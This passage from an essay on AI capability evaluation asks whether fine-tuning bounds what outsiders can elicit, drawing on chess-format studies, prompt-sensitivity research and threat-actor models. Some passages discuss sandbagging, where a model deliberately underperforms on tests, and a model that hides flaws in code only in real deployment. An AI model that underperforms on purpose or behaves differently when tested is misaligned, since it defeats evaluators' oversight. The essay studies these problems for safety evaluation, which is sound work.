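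Chapman also counted how often each pair of models chose the same move. The five trained block-format models agreed with one another more than any other group did, which suggests that training led them to play in nearly the same way. The trained message-format models agreed with the trained block-format models less often than the untrained block-format models did. Training on separate messages apparently did not get the model to play as it did when it saw the game as one block.

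None of the chat models that Chapman fine-tuned on chess played legal moves as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had no chess fine-tuning from Chapman. This comparison is weaker evidence about format because it is between different models. Chapman suggests that either the chat format or the training that turns a model into a chatbot had made the chat models worse at chess under every prompt.

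These results support the first view on wording but count against it on layout. An evaluator would have got roughly the same score after training on any of the five block formats, but one who trained on separate messages, a natural choice for a chat model, would have reported too low a score.

### From one game to many small actors

Chapman concluded that fine-tuning without a search over formats cannot put an upper bound on what a large number of small actors will achieve. If enough people each choose a format, one of them is likely to choose a better one than the developer did. In the chess case, that person would only need to paste in the moves differently and would not need a larger budget than the developer's.

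For chess, the better format is easy to guess, because millions of games in books and on websites use it. Tasks like METR's tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers and adapt to new conditions have no standard notation. The evaluator must decide how to present files, error messages and the record of earlier steps. Chapman thinks some untried simple formats could give much better results.

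Chapman also argued that people differ from language models because a person who plays chess keeps a picture of the board in mind and needs only a little practice to use a new notation. A reader replied that this ability separates people who understand a subject from people who don't, and recalled Richard Feynman's account of students in Brazil who had memorized their physics and could not answer a question put in different words. The reply seems right, but it does not solve the evaluator's problem. If a model's skill depends on how the task is presented, one format will not reveal all of it.

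### Objections to the chess study

The most detailed criticism came from one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, who objected that the study did not report how many examples Chapman trained on. The critic would not have been surprised if an unfamiliar format needed many more examples than a familiar one, but would have been surprised if it needed a huge number. The objection is serious because a model that has stopped improving can have the same score as one that has had too little training. A graph of performance against the number of examples would help to distinguish the two.

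If more examples would have closed the gap, the study would show that the wrong format means elicitation takes more examples, not that it lowers the capability that can be elicited. This would still matter in practice, because an evaluator who stops at 500 examples when the format needs 20,000 will report too low a ceiling, and an outsider with a better format can exceed it with 500.

Chapman also does not give the value of N. A small N gives the model fewer chances to find a good move, so a format that starts out worse may also produce worse training examples. Part of the gap could then come from poor examples, which also held back the password-locked models. Chapman writes that the training data were constant across formats, but this could mean the same positions or the same moves. Training every model on Stockfish's own moves would have shown whether poor examples caused part of the gap.

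The critic also asked whether Chapman had tried different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data. In the password experiments, training with the wrong settings elicited far too little capability. Settings that suit the block format may not suit separate messages, where the model has more to learn. An evaluator could check this in a few days, so it is a good reason to doubt that the gap is permanent.

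Another worry was that Chapman may have made only one training run per format, since runs with the same settings can give very different results. But chance is a poor explanation for the direction of the result. If five models of each kind differed only by chance, all five block-format models would outperform all five message-format models about once in 252 times. Single runs still leave the size of the gap uncertain, and repeating them would not correct a setting that was wrong for every message-format model.

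The critic also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a LoRA too small to train the model effectively, which outsiders can't check. If the critic is right, the result applies well to small actors who rent such a service, and less well to the developer, who can train all the weights. The ceiling comes from the developer's training, so stronger training might have brought the message format up to the level of the block format, and the ceiling would then have held.

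The objection that most limits the study is that chess may be close to the worst case for format dependence. GPT-3.5 had probably read a huge number of games in exactly this notation, so any other layout might make it play worse, much as GPT-4 gets worse when it has to write in base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Few tasks have one notation that appears in so much public text. Computer code does, and perhaps chemical formulas do, but planning a long project does not.

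Both this critic and a second commenter thought the original title, "Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation", was too strong. The current title covers only GPT-3.5 and chess. The second commenter added that small changes to a fine-tuning set-up often have large effects, for reasons that have little to do with format. Intensive fine-tuning might still elicit more capability than intensive prompting, which is closer to what people mean when they call fine-tuning an upper bound.

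Given the objections, the study is a counterexample to the inference only as evaluators might carelessly apply it. Someone chose a sensible format, trained on it and got a lower score than the same training with another sensible format would have given. The study does not show that a careful developer who varied the settings and had enough examples and access to all the weights would have made the same mistake.

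### Getting better chess by prompting alone

Other experiments with models of that generation suggest why layout mattered so much. In *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a forum post that predates Chapman's study, ChatGPT-3.5 played legally for about 20 to 30 moves, at roughly 1000 Elo, when the writer sent it the full record of the game before each of its moves. In ordinary conversation, it could not find a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4. The writer guessed that a full record looks like the games the model had read, which are seldom broken up by conversation.

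*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) found a similar dependence in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Given plain game records, the model made at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one. When Carlini rewrote the game histories of chess puzzles so that the same positions arose through legal but absurd moves, the model did only half as well. The absurd moves may have led it to imitate weak players, or it may have failed to track the pieces. Either way, the game history had a large effect on the model's choice of move, even though it hardly matters for choosing the best one.

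In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight ran 13 models against Stockfish on its lowest setting. As Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the one surprise in a generally poor field. Even a space at the end of the prompt made the downloadable models play much worse. A forum post about the experiment, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, lists Dynomight's four possible explanations:

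- Large models learn chess, but the training that makes them follow instructions destroys it.
- This model had read more chess games than the others.
- Some model designs suit chess better.
- Different kinds of training data compete with one another.

A week later Dynomight had a partial answer, which Willison (2024) summarizes in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. GPT-4o, a chat model, could play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when the prompt included three examples of a game so far with a valid next move and had the model repeat the whole game before giving its move. Chat training had therefore left most or all of the ability intact.

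The second change instructs the model to rewrite the game as an unbroken record before choosing a move, so that record comes just before the move however the user's messages were formatted. The same instruction might have helped Chapman's message-format models, and it would have taken almost no effort to try. Because a user can ask the model to rewrite the input in a better format, it is also hard to list all the formats somebody might use.

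Examples greatly helped GPT-4o in Dynomight's test but hurt gpt-3.5-turbo in Chapman's, though Dynomight's examples showed whole games with a next move and Chapman's showed only how to write moves. An evaluator who concluded from Chapman's test that examples are harmful would have missed one of the two best improvements. Dynomight also tried some fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing.

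The chess in the training data probably matters as well. According to Willison, OpenAI has written that GPT-4's original training included game records, only from players rated 1800 or higher. This fits the idea that the block format works by resembling those records. The training data may also explain why no other company's models had played chess well by late 2024.

### Layout and wording in newer models

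Newer models might depend less on format, since many of them write out their reasoning first and can use it to rebuild the position. The results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models and found that performance still varied widely with the conversation and prompt format. The models got no record of earlier moves, but they could ask for a drawing of the board and a list of legal moves. They had to answer in UCI notation, which gives a move's starting and ending squares, as in "e7e5".

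Under these conditions, a version of GPT-4o played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, winning one, drawing 27 and losing two. Dynomight had gotten a model of the same name to play nearly as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which observers rated at around 1800 Elo. The two tests used different opponents, handled illegal moves differently and may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but such differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Someone who knew only the result against the random opponent would have badly underestimated how well GPT-4o could play chess.

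Researchers disagree about how much the game record still matters. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites earlier work in which models improved substantially when they also received it. *ChessArena* (2025) found that adding it changed results by only 1% to 5%, but that the notation of the record helped when the model had no list of legal moves. The record may therefore matter mainly when a model must work out the legal moves itself. *Game Arena* (2026) describes a competition in which models get both the current position and the full record, but no list of legal moves, and can try again after an illegal move.

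Adding one sentence to a prompt can have opposite effects on similar models. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) added a statement of who was winning to the prompts of two models with about 3 billion weights, both trained on the same collection of text. The share of legal moves rose from 5.5% to 20% in one model and fell from 19.3% to 3.1% in the other. Other researchers had made two versions of ChessGPT by training the second model on a large collection of chess text. In these versions, the added sentence lowered the share of legal moves from 83.7% to 81% and from 76.3% to 66.3%. Heavy training had greatly raised the share of legal moves and reduced the effect of the sentence without eliminating it.

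Searching over wording has brought smaller gains. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, used six automatic methods to improve the prompts of eight models on 559 chess puzzles. They started from one sentence, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The largest gain was 7.57 percentage points, from 26.3% to 33.9%, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Four models had no significant gain from any method, and for GPT-5.6 Luna no method raised the average.

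All six methods searched over instructions and worked examples but kept the same basic layout, which gave the current position in a standard one-line code called FEN and listed the legal moves. The modest gains are therefore consistent with Chapman's finding that layout can matter where wording doesn't, and they give little indication of how much a search over layouts would have gained. The best prompt for one model was often a poor one for another. The prompt behind the largest gain made five of the seven other models worse, so an evaluator can't search once and reuse the result for every model. Although the puzzle scores rose, Lesort and colleagues found no significant improvement in move quality when three of the models played on from opening positions.

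### Formats that still matter after training

The later experiment closest to Chapman's is in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They used reinforcement learning to train two downloadable models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on chess puzzles, and repeated the training with different formats. Results were almost the same whether the models were given the current position, the record of moves or both. But models that answered in SAN learned well, while those that answered in UCI notation ended up substantially worse. Hwang and colleagues suspect this is because SAN was much more common in the models' original training text.

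Training therefore removed the dependence on one part of the format but not on another. This supports the second view more directly than Chapman's study does, because Hwang and colleagues report their settings: 150 training steps, eight attempts per position and about 14 hours on four high-end graphics processors. However, the two models knew very little chess. Given a position and up to five moves, neither could ever write down the resulting position. The results may therefore reflect how a format affects learning more than how it affects access to a skill the model already has.

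The list of legal moves mattered even more. Without it, the models learned nothing useful. The list contains no new information for anyone who knows the rules, since the position determines it, and a free program can produce it instantly. An evaluator who left it out would have concluded that this training cannot improve the models' chess, and a hobbyist could have disproved that conclusion by including the list.

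Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, found that training a model first on single best moves or first on sequences of moves led to about equally strong chess play after reinforcement learning. However, the model trained first on single best moves gave reasons that did not match its moves. Both versions were based on a small model with 7 billion weights, and the work produced models that beat leading downloadable reasoning models at chess.

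With much more training, a different format may work better. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, trained one small model on records of chess moves and fine-tuned another, a Llama model, on board positions in FEN. The model with board positions chose Stockfish's best move 58% of the time, against 40% for the other, and was about 500 Elo stronger. The comparison is loose, because the models also differed in design and data and each had only one training run. A plausible reason for the result is that a model given only moves must work out where the pieces are before it can choose, whereas FEN gives their positions directly.

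This result depended on how the model read its input. The Llama model normally reads common groups of letters as single units, so a pawn and a king side by side, "pk", could merge into one. Trained that way, it failed to learn. When Junkin and Nathanson had it read one character at a time, it chose the best move 58% of the time after training, up from 0.6% before. Anyone who had tried only the normal format would have reported that the training failed.

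GPT-3.5 played chess best when given the familiar record of moves, and users found that it handled board positions in FEN badly. If board positions overtake move records after enough training, an evaluator can't reliably find the best format by comparing prompts on the untrained model and training only on the winner. The search would have to include training runs in several formats, at more than one budget, which takes much more compute than trying prompts.

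## The view that a ceiling holds only for named actors at a named time

An evaluator can train on many input formats, and someone with more time, different skills or next year's methods might still find a better one. On this view, an evaluator can defend a ceiling only if it is limited to certain people and a certain time, as in "Nobody working alone with $1,000 and the methods published by December 2026 can get this model above 60%."

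### The evaluator as a stand-in

*When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives the fullest argument for this view. A developer can't test every future attacker, so it uses a red team, a group at least as capable as the attackers, to stand in for them. If the red team can't get the model to do something dangerous, weaker attackers shouldn't be able to either. The ceiling is therefore only as reliable as the comparison of the two groups' skill and labor. The essay's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try. But they would be less capable than the whole community that modifies downloadable models.

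Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, set the same condition, that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, which keep their abilities secret, so evaluators wouldn't know what level to match. This kind of ceiling is therefore easier to support for small actors than for states.

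Small actors still differ a great deal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the same model creates very different risks for a novice and a trained expert. AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power.

Developers seldom give much detail about the actors they have in mind. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) surveyed the safety policies of 12 developers. The company Magic gives one of the most specific descriptions, an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Microsoft's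 policy says that the resources for elicitation should match those of the relevant actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) approves of this link but notes that the policy could describe those resources more fully.

Zhang proposes describing each actor by skill with AI models, knowledge of the subject, organization, equipment, money and time. The categories run from under $1,000 to over $10 million for money, and from under a day to over six months for time. These details can change the result a lot. For example, Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better fits the time and money an actor has. If a model succeeds on 1% of tries, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in five tries and about 63% in a hundred.

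### How access changes the comparison

An evaluator's main advantage over small actors is often better access to the model, and how much of that advantage remains depends on how the developer releases the model.

| Access | What a small actor can change | What the developer can still do | What only the evaluator has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Wording, input format, worked examples and number of tries; with access through code, also the scaffold | Filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts | Fine-tuning, and versions of the model without safety training |
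| A fine-tuning service | All of the above, plus the training examples and any settings the service offers | All of the above, plus screening the training examples | Free choice of training method, and training of all the weights |
| Open weights | Everything, including the weights, the safety training and the model's internal activity | Nothing to the copies that people already have | At most, more skill, labor or money |

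Barnett and Thiergart note that attackers are in nearly the same position as evaluators when a model's weights are open. The same is true if someone steals the weights. A ceiling that relies on methods only the evaluator can use therefore also depends on the developer keeping the weights secure.

### When nobody is trying to elicit anything

The discussion so far has concerned what the essay calls human-bounding elicitation, which puts a ceiling on what people could get from a model by deliberately prompting, scaffolding or training it. The essay distinguishes this from generalization-bounding elicitation, which puts a ceiling on what a model might do because something it encounters in use brings out behavior that the test did not. For example, a model might be bad at hiding flaws in code during a test but good at it when working on a company's real software, without anyone at the company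 asking it to. There are no attackers to compare a red team with in this case, so the evaluator needs a stand-in for the model itself, such as a version trained to do the dangerous task as well as it can.

The essay's argument for fine-tuning concerns this problem, and it has three premises:

1. If the model underperforms on the test problems, it also underperforms on the training problems.
2. Underperforming in training gives the model a higher error or a lower reward.
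3. Where that happens, training removes the underperformance, on the test problems too.

The premises also matter for small actors, because if one premise is false, a red team that relies on fine-tuning is a weaker stand-in than it seems.

The training problems may not cover the weakness. Suppose a developer collects ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the rest. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test half, training does nothing about it. Developers sometimes make the halves differ so that training can't simply teach the tested skill, which makes such gaps more likely. Long answers add another mismatch between training and testing. In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts the next word of human-written text, but in a test it continues its own text. A model that can tell the difference could do well in training and still hold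 back in the test. To make this harder, developers can insert human passages at irregular points in the model's answers and train on the result.

Training may also fail to penalize underperformance if the examples show people's strategies and the model could do better with a different one, as in Q*bert. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people attempting the same tasks. Training the agents to imitate those people would teach them to check less often, which might make them worse at the tasks. Developers can put more effort into the examples, for instance by spending a week on something the model does in five minutes, but this only helps if they know what a better answer looks like.

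Even with good examples, training may leave the weakness in place. If a model underperforms on one task in 500, fixing that task barely changes its average error, so training does little to fix it. This matters if success at any one of the 500 would be dangerous. Some abilities may also be impractical to train. A model that learned to improve from a few days of experience might also be able to improve over a month, and the developer may have no workable way to train it on month-long tasks. The chess result, if it survives the objections, also counts against the third premise.

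The essay expects fine-tuning on a few examples to be enough to remove deliberate sandbagging, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. It also allows for some error if the evaluator adds a safety margin to the score, and it does not conclude that fine-tuning usually fails.

### Methods that keep improving

These arguments assume that the model and everything around it stay as they were during the test, but in practice methods change. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first could exploit only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% of them in one attempt and 100% when it had several.

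No red team can match the whole AI research community, and the essay doesn't claim that one can. It recommends treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the evaluation as methods improve. The red team can read the same papers as a lone terrorist, so even if it falls behind the research community, it should stay ahead of that person, and each result then holds until the next test.

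Repeating the test is useful only if the developer can act on the result. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add filters or withdraw access, but one that has released the weights can't recall the copies after learning that the ceiling has failed. Setting a ceiling for open weights therefore requires forecasting how much elicitation methods will improve for as long as people use the model, which is much harder than matching the methods of today's attackers.

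Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because nobody can tell when elicitation is complete. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for tests of behavior, unless the model cooperates. Both conclusions concern everything a model could do, but a ceiling for small actors doesn't have to cover that much. Barnett and Thiergart say that for misuse, evaluators only need to consider what humans can elicit. There may therefore be good reason to think that a certain group won't get a model to do something, even if nobody can show that the model is incapable of it.

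### The arithmetic of many attempts

Invented numbers can illustrate how a ceiling depends on how many people try. Suppose each person tries one input format, independently of the others, and scores across formats follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The expected best of n tries is

m + s × κ(n),

where κ(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one try, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table uses a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5.

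Its last column covers a different case, where 2% of formats belong to a much better cluster that scores, say, 85. As with pass@k, the chance that at least one of n tries lands in that cluster is 1 − 0.98^n.

| Independent tries | Expected best score on the bell curve | Chance of finding the better cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2% |
| 10 | 67.7 | 18% |
| 100 | 72.5 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 76.2 | almost 100% |

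Extra tries bring smaller and smaller gains on the bell curve. An evaluator who tried ten formats would have to add about nine points to match the expected best of 1,000 outsiders, and a few more to be safe. A margin of that size doesn't help with the cluster. The evaluator would have an 82% chance of missing it, and in that case couldn't tell from the ten scores that it existed.

People who trust fine-tuning expect it to remove most of the dependence on format. In this calculation, the standard deviation after training might then be 1, and the expected best of 1,000 tries would be only 63.2. People who want a search over formats expect clusters like the two in the chess study, but the better cluster there was large enough that a few tries would probably have found it.

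Real results may not follow a bell curve. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The paper measured how likely each request was to get the information out of a model, then used a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how well the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 would work. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to a transformed version of these probabilities were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for forecasts that extended the trend among the ten most effective requests in the sample. An evaluator estimating what many outsiders could achieve should therefore focus mainly on the best few formats. But neither method would reveal a cluster that was absent from the sample, and the simulated attackers did not learn from earlier tries.

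Ruling out a rare cluster of much better formats takes many tries. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many are needed in tests that look for harmful answers. If 1% of tries would reveal the harm, it takes 299 tries to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. By the same formula, it takes 149 tries to rule out a cluster that contains 2% of formats. Few evaluators will do that many when each try is a training run. If they did 20 runs and found no much better format, they could say with 95% confidence only that such formats make up at most 14% of the total.

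### Correlated tries and lucky scores

Tries are rarely independent, because people copy one another. Kaur uses a standard correction, in which n tries made in groups of m count as only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tries, where ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose 100 people belong to four online forums of 25 members each, and the correlation is 0.1. They count as about 29 independent tries, and their chance of finding the 2% cluster falls from 87% to about 45%. Kaur treats this kind of calculation as a rough approximation.

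The correction applies to evaluators too, and probably more strongly, since members of one team share software, habits and ideas about sensible formats. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. One trial can still be strong evidence if the expert nearly always finds an ability that is there and seldom reports one that isn't. To estimate how often the expert succeeds, the evaluator can run the same search on a model known to have the ability, such as a password-locked model.

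Automated searches also tend to produce similar candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that scored better. The four rewrites in each round affected the answers in similar ways. The first round often improved on a one-sentence instruction, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they were meant to replace. A thousand such attempts may therefore achieve much less than a thousand independent ones.

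On a small test set, a format can score well by chance. Suppose ten formats all have a true score of 60%, and each is tested on a different set of 16 questions. The measured scores will have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the best of the ten will score about 79% on average. With 256 questions each, the best will score about 65%.

Hu and Tang found errors of this size in practice. After a search with 16 test questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points after a search with 256. They also tested GEPA, a published program for improving prompts, on sorting bank customers' questions by topic. With 16 test questions, GEPA's own scores rose by 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. If an outsider reports beating a ceiling by 15 points, an evaluator should check the result on new problems before concluding that the ceiling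 was wrong.

Having few test questions can also limit what small actors achieve. On another sorting task, one small model gained 14 points on new questions after a search with 16 test questions, and 24 points after a search with 256. An actor who can collect only a few questions with known answers may pick a worse format than one who has hundreds.

Extra tries also do little for an actor who can't recognize a success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The group with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day and submitted their first requests for laboratory materials sooner. But the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and the two groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

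### The best actor and the typical actor

The best result among 1,000 people is a poor guide to what most of them can do. In the illustration, someone would almost certainly find the better cluster, but about 980 would not. Those who missed it would average 60, the same as one person trying alone.

Typical users may even get less from a model than an evaluator's simplest test does. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience access to several leading models, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. But the models often did better alone, with a plain prompt and no worked examples. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.492 and the novices using them 0.253, and on the LAB-Bench biology questions, the models scored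 0.605 and the novices 0.422. Some participants may have trusted the models too little, since 83% tried to verify the answers and about half were unsure what to believe when models disagreed. The novices did better on some tests, such as the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211.

An evaluator's score can overstate what the typical small actor can elicit and understate what the best one can. Which actor matters more depends on the harm. If one success would be a catastrophe, as with a pandemic virus, the ceiling has to cover the best actor. For fraud, where the damage grows with the number of people who can do it, the typical actor may matter more.

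Sharing can quickly narrow the difference. Anyone can paste in a prompt someone else found, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a fine-tuned model someone else has put online, without knowing how to train one. They still have to recognize when the model is wrong, which a copied prompt won't teach them. The developer of a closed model may notice a dangerous prompt spreading and block it, but a developer can't see or block prompts when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

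## Does fine-tuning remove dependence on input format?

The usual inference from a fine-tuning score to a capability ceiling assumes that training on other input formats would have produced about the same score. Whether a model trained on one format still works when the format changes is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse. The small grid shows them separately, using figures from *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026). Choi trained Qwen3-8B, a downloadable model with 8 billion weights, to judge whether an Amazon product fits a customer's search. Phrasings 1 and 10 are two wordings of the same instruction.

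| | Tested on phrasing 1 | Tested on phrasing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Trained on phrasing 1 | 69.6% | 68.6% |
| Trained on phrasing 10 | 68.6% | 69.7% |

Each of the lower rows shows carry-over, which is how well a model trained on one format does on another. Here, changing the phrasing lowers each trained model's score by about one point. The diagonal shows own-format scores, where each model is trained and tested on the same format. These are 69.6% and 69.7%, so training closed the 2.5-point gap that the two phrasings started with.

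The ceiling depends on how well each model scores on the format it was trained on, because an outsider can choose which format to train on. Suppose a model trained on format A scores 60% on every format, and a model trained on format B scores 80% on every format. An evaluator who trained only on A would set the ceiling 20 points too low, even though training carries over perfectly between formats. If each model instead scored 80% on its own format and 40% on the other, training would carry over poorly, but an evaluator who trained and tested only on A would still set the ceiling correctly. Poor carry-over causes other problems, such as too low a score when an evaluator trains on one format and tests on another.

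### How much performance varies before training

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only surface details of prompts, such as spacing, separators and capital letters, changing "Passage:" to "PASSAGE" and a line break, for example. Their program, FormatSpread, searches for the best and worst formats for a task, and they call the difference in accuracy between the two the spread. For GPT-3.5, across 320 formats and 53 tasks, the median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. The search cost less than $10 per task on average, which almost any small actor could afford. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

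Later models show the same weakness. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 characters on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18 to 29 points on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and by 16 points on a Llama model with 70 billion. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?", but it averaged 69% across all 30, so most characters did little harm.

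When Su and colleagues added a line telling the large Llama model which separator to expect, its average on a common-sense test rose from 52% to 78%.

Neither study fine-tuned a model separately on each format, so these spreads belong in the top row of the grid. They show how much format dependence training would have to remove.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation of why rewording matters at all. Take two prompts with the same meaning, and let h₀ and h₁ be the model's activity at some layer when it reads each of them (its hidden states). If the states are close enough for a linear approximation, the difference between the log probabilities that the model gives to the right answer y is at most

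‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The first factor measures how strongly a small change in the hidden state affects the answer, and the second measures how far apart the two states are. If a model brought the two prompts to nearly the same state, their wording could hardly affect the answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the distance grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones.

A high upper bound allows a large difference but does not cause one. The more convincing evidence is that sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at one layer. They suggest that a model has to learn each wording separately, which would explain why training on one wording may not help equally with the others. But their models had at most 4 billion weights, and they did no fine-tuning.

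### Whether a trained model copes with other formats

One reason to expect poor carry-over to other input formats is that a model apparently learns the format of its training examples first, because nearly all of them share it, and most of the task later. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) compares the weight changes from a real task with those from a scrambled version that keeps only the format. The two point in almost the same direction at the start of training, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity is about 0.2 after 400 steps.

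*Amuro and Char* (2024), a study of how original training and fine-tuning interact, tested fine-tuned models with three formats: the one used in training, bare inputs and outputs, and a written instruction. The models did worst with the bare format. This is consistent with the paper's hypothesis that fine-tuning fits a model to one task format.

Still, a model can fit one format best and depend less on format than it did before. Choi measured this directly. Instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation of a model's scores across a set of instructions that all describe the same task:

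S(θ) = standard deviation of M(θ, I₁), …, M(θ, I_K),

where θ is the model, I₁ to I_K are the instructions, and M is the score with a given instruction. The effect of training is S afterwards minus S before. A negative number means that the wording matters less than it did.

The main task was to rank web passages by how well they answer a search query. Choi used LoRA to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on 10,000 query-passage pairs, half of them relevant. Each model was trained with one fixed instruction, either a short one or one that spelled out what counts as relevant, and then tested with ten other instructions. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the best passages are near the top of the first ten. The table gives S, averaged over three training runs.

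| Model | S before training | S after training, short instruction | S after training, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 (down 71%) | 0.0299 (down 67%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 (down 57%) | 0.0152 (down 54%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 (no reliable change) | 0.0189 (no reliable change) |

Before training, the smallest model's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the instruction. After training on the short instruction, its score ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, so it did as well with the worst instruction as it had with the best one before training.

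The 8-billion-weight model was not very sensitive to wording before fine-tuning, and neither change in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the two changes differ from each other by 0.0103 (95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and the difference had the same direction in all three runs. A third instruction, also more explicit than the short one, gave almost the same result as the detailed one. Training on a fuller definition of relevance therefore left this model more dependent on wording than training on the short version did. The instructions differed in both length and strictness, so it is unclear which was responsible. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction that could be due to chance, and Mistral-7B showed none.

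All of this concerns carry-over. The effect is also small at 8 billion weights, where the standard deviation is 0.01 or 0.02 and the average score is about 0.74.

Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, found that more dependence remained in a model of the same size. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on tests of reasoning and reading comprehension and measured its accuracy with 50 prompts it had not seen in training. Before training, the standard deviation of accuracy across these prompts was 8.4 percentage points, averaged over the tests. After training on a single prompt, it was between 3.5 and 4.8 points, depending on how they chose the prompt. Training on one prompt therefore removed roughly half of the variation, although the researchers present it as a cause of fragility.

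Their remedy, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning (PAFT), draws on about 400 phrasings and switches to a new one every few training steps. This cut the standard deviation to 1.6 points and raised average accuracy on the unseen prompts to 88%, compared with 80% to 83% for single-prompt training. About ten good prompts gave most of the benefit, so even a hobbyist could use the method.

The choice of a single training prompt also mattered. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, average accuracy on unseen prompts was 67% with one training prompt and 78% with another. All the models were tested on the same unseen prompts, so the 11-point gap measures how well training carried over to new prompts. The two models might have been equally accurate on their own training prompts, so the gap shouldn't be read as a difference in what training can elicit.

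Variety in the training data helps only if it covers the ways later inputs will vary. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with many different separator characters, but it remained just as sensitive to the choice of character. They suspect this was because the training data, a general collection of instructions and answers, contained no worked examples for the characters to separate.

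### What an average can hide

A model can score the same under two phrasings even when its answers depend heavily on phrasing. Suppose it gets questions 1 and 2 right and questions 3 and 4 wrong with phrasing A, and does the reverse with phrasing B. It scores 50% both times, so S is zero, but whether it gets each question right depends on the phrasing.

The effect of a phrasing often seems to depend on the example. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), separated the sources of variation in four models. The interaction between phrasing and example made up 54% of per-example variability on average, and over 70% on some tasks. Training on many phrasings raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variability. This is consistent with the PAFT result, which concerns how average accuracy varies across prompts.

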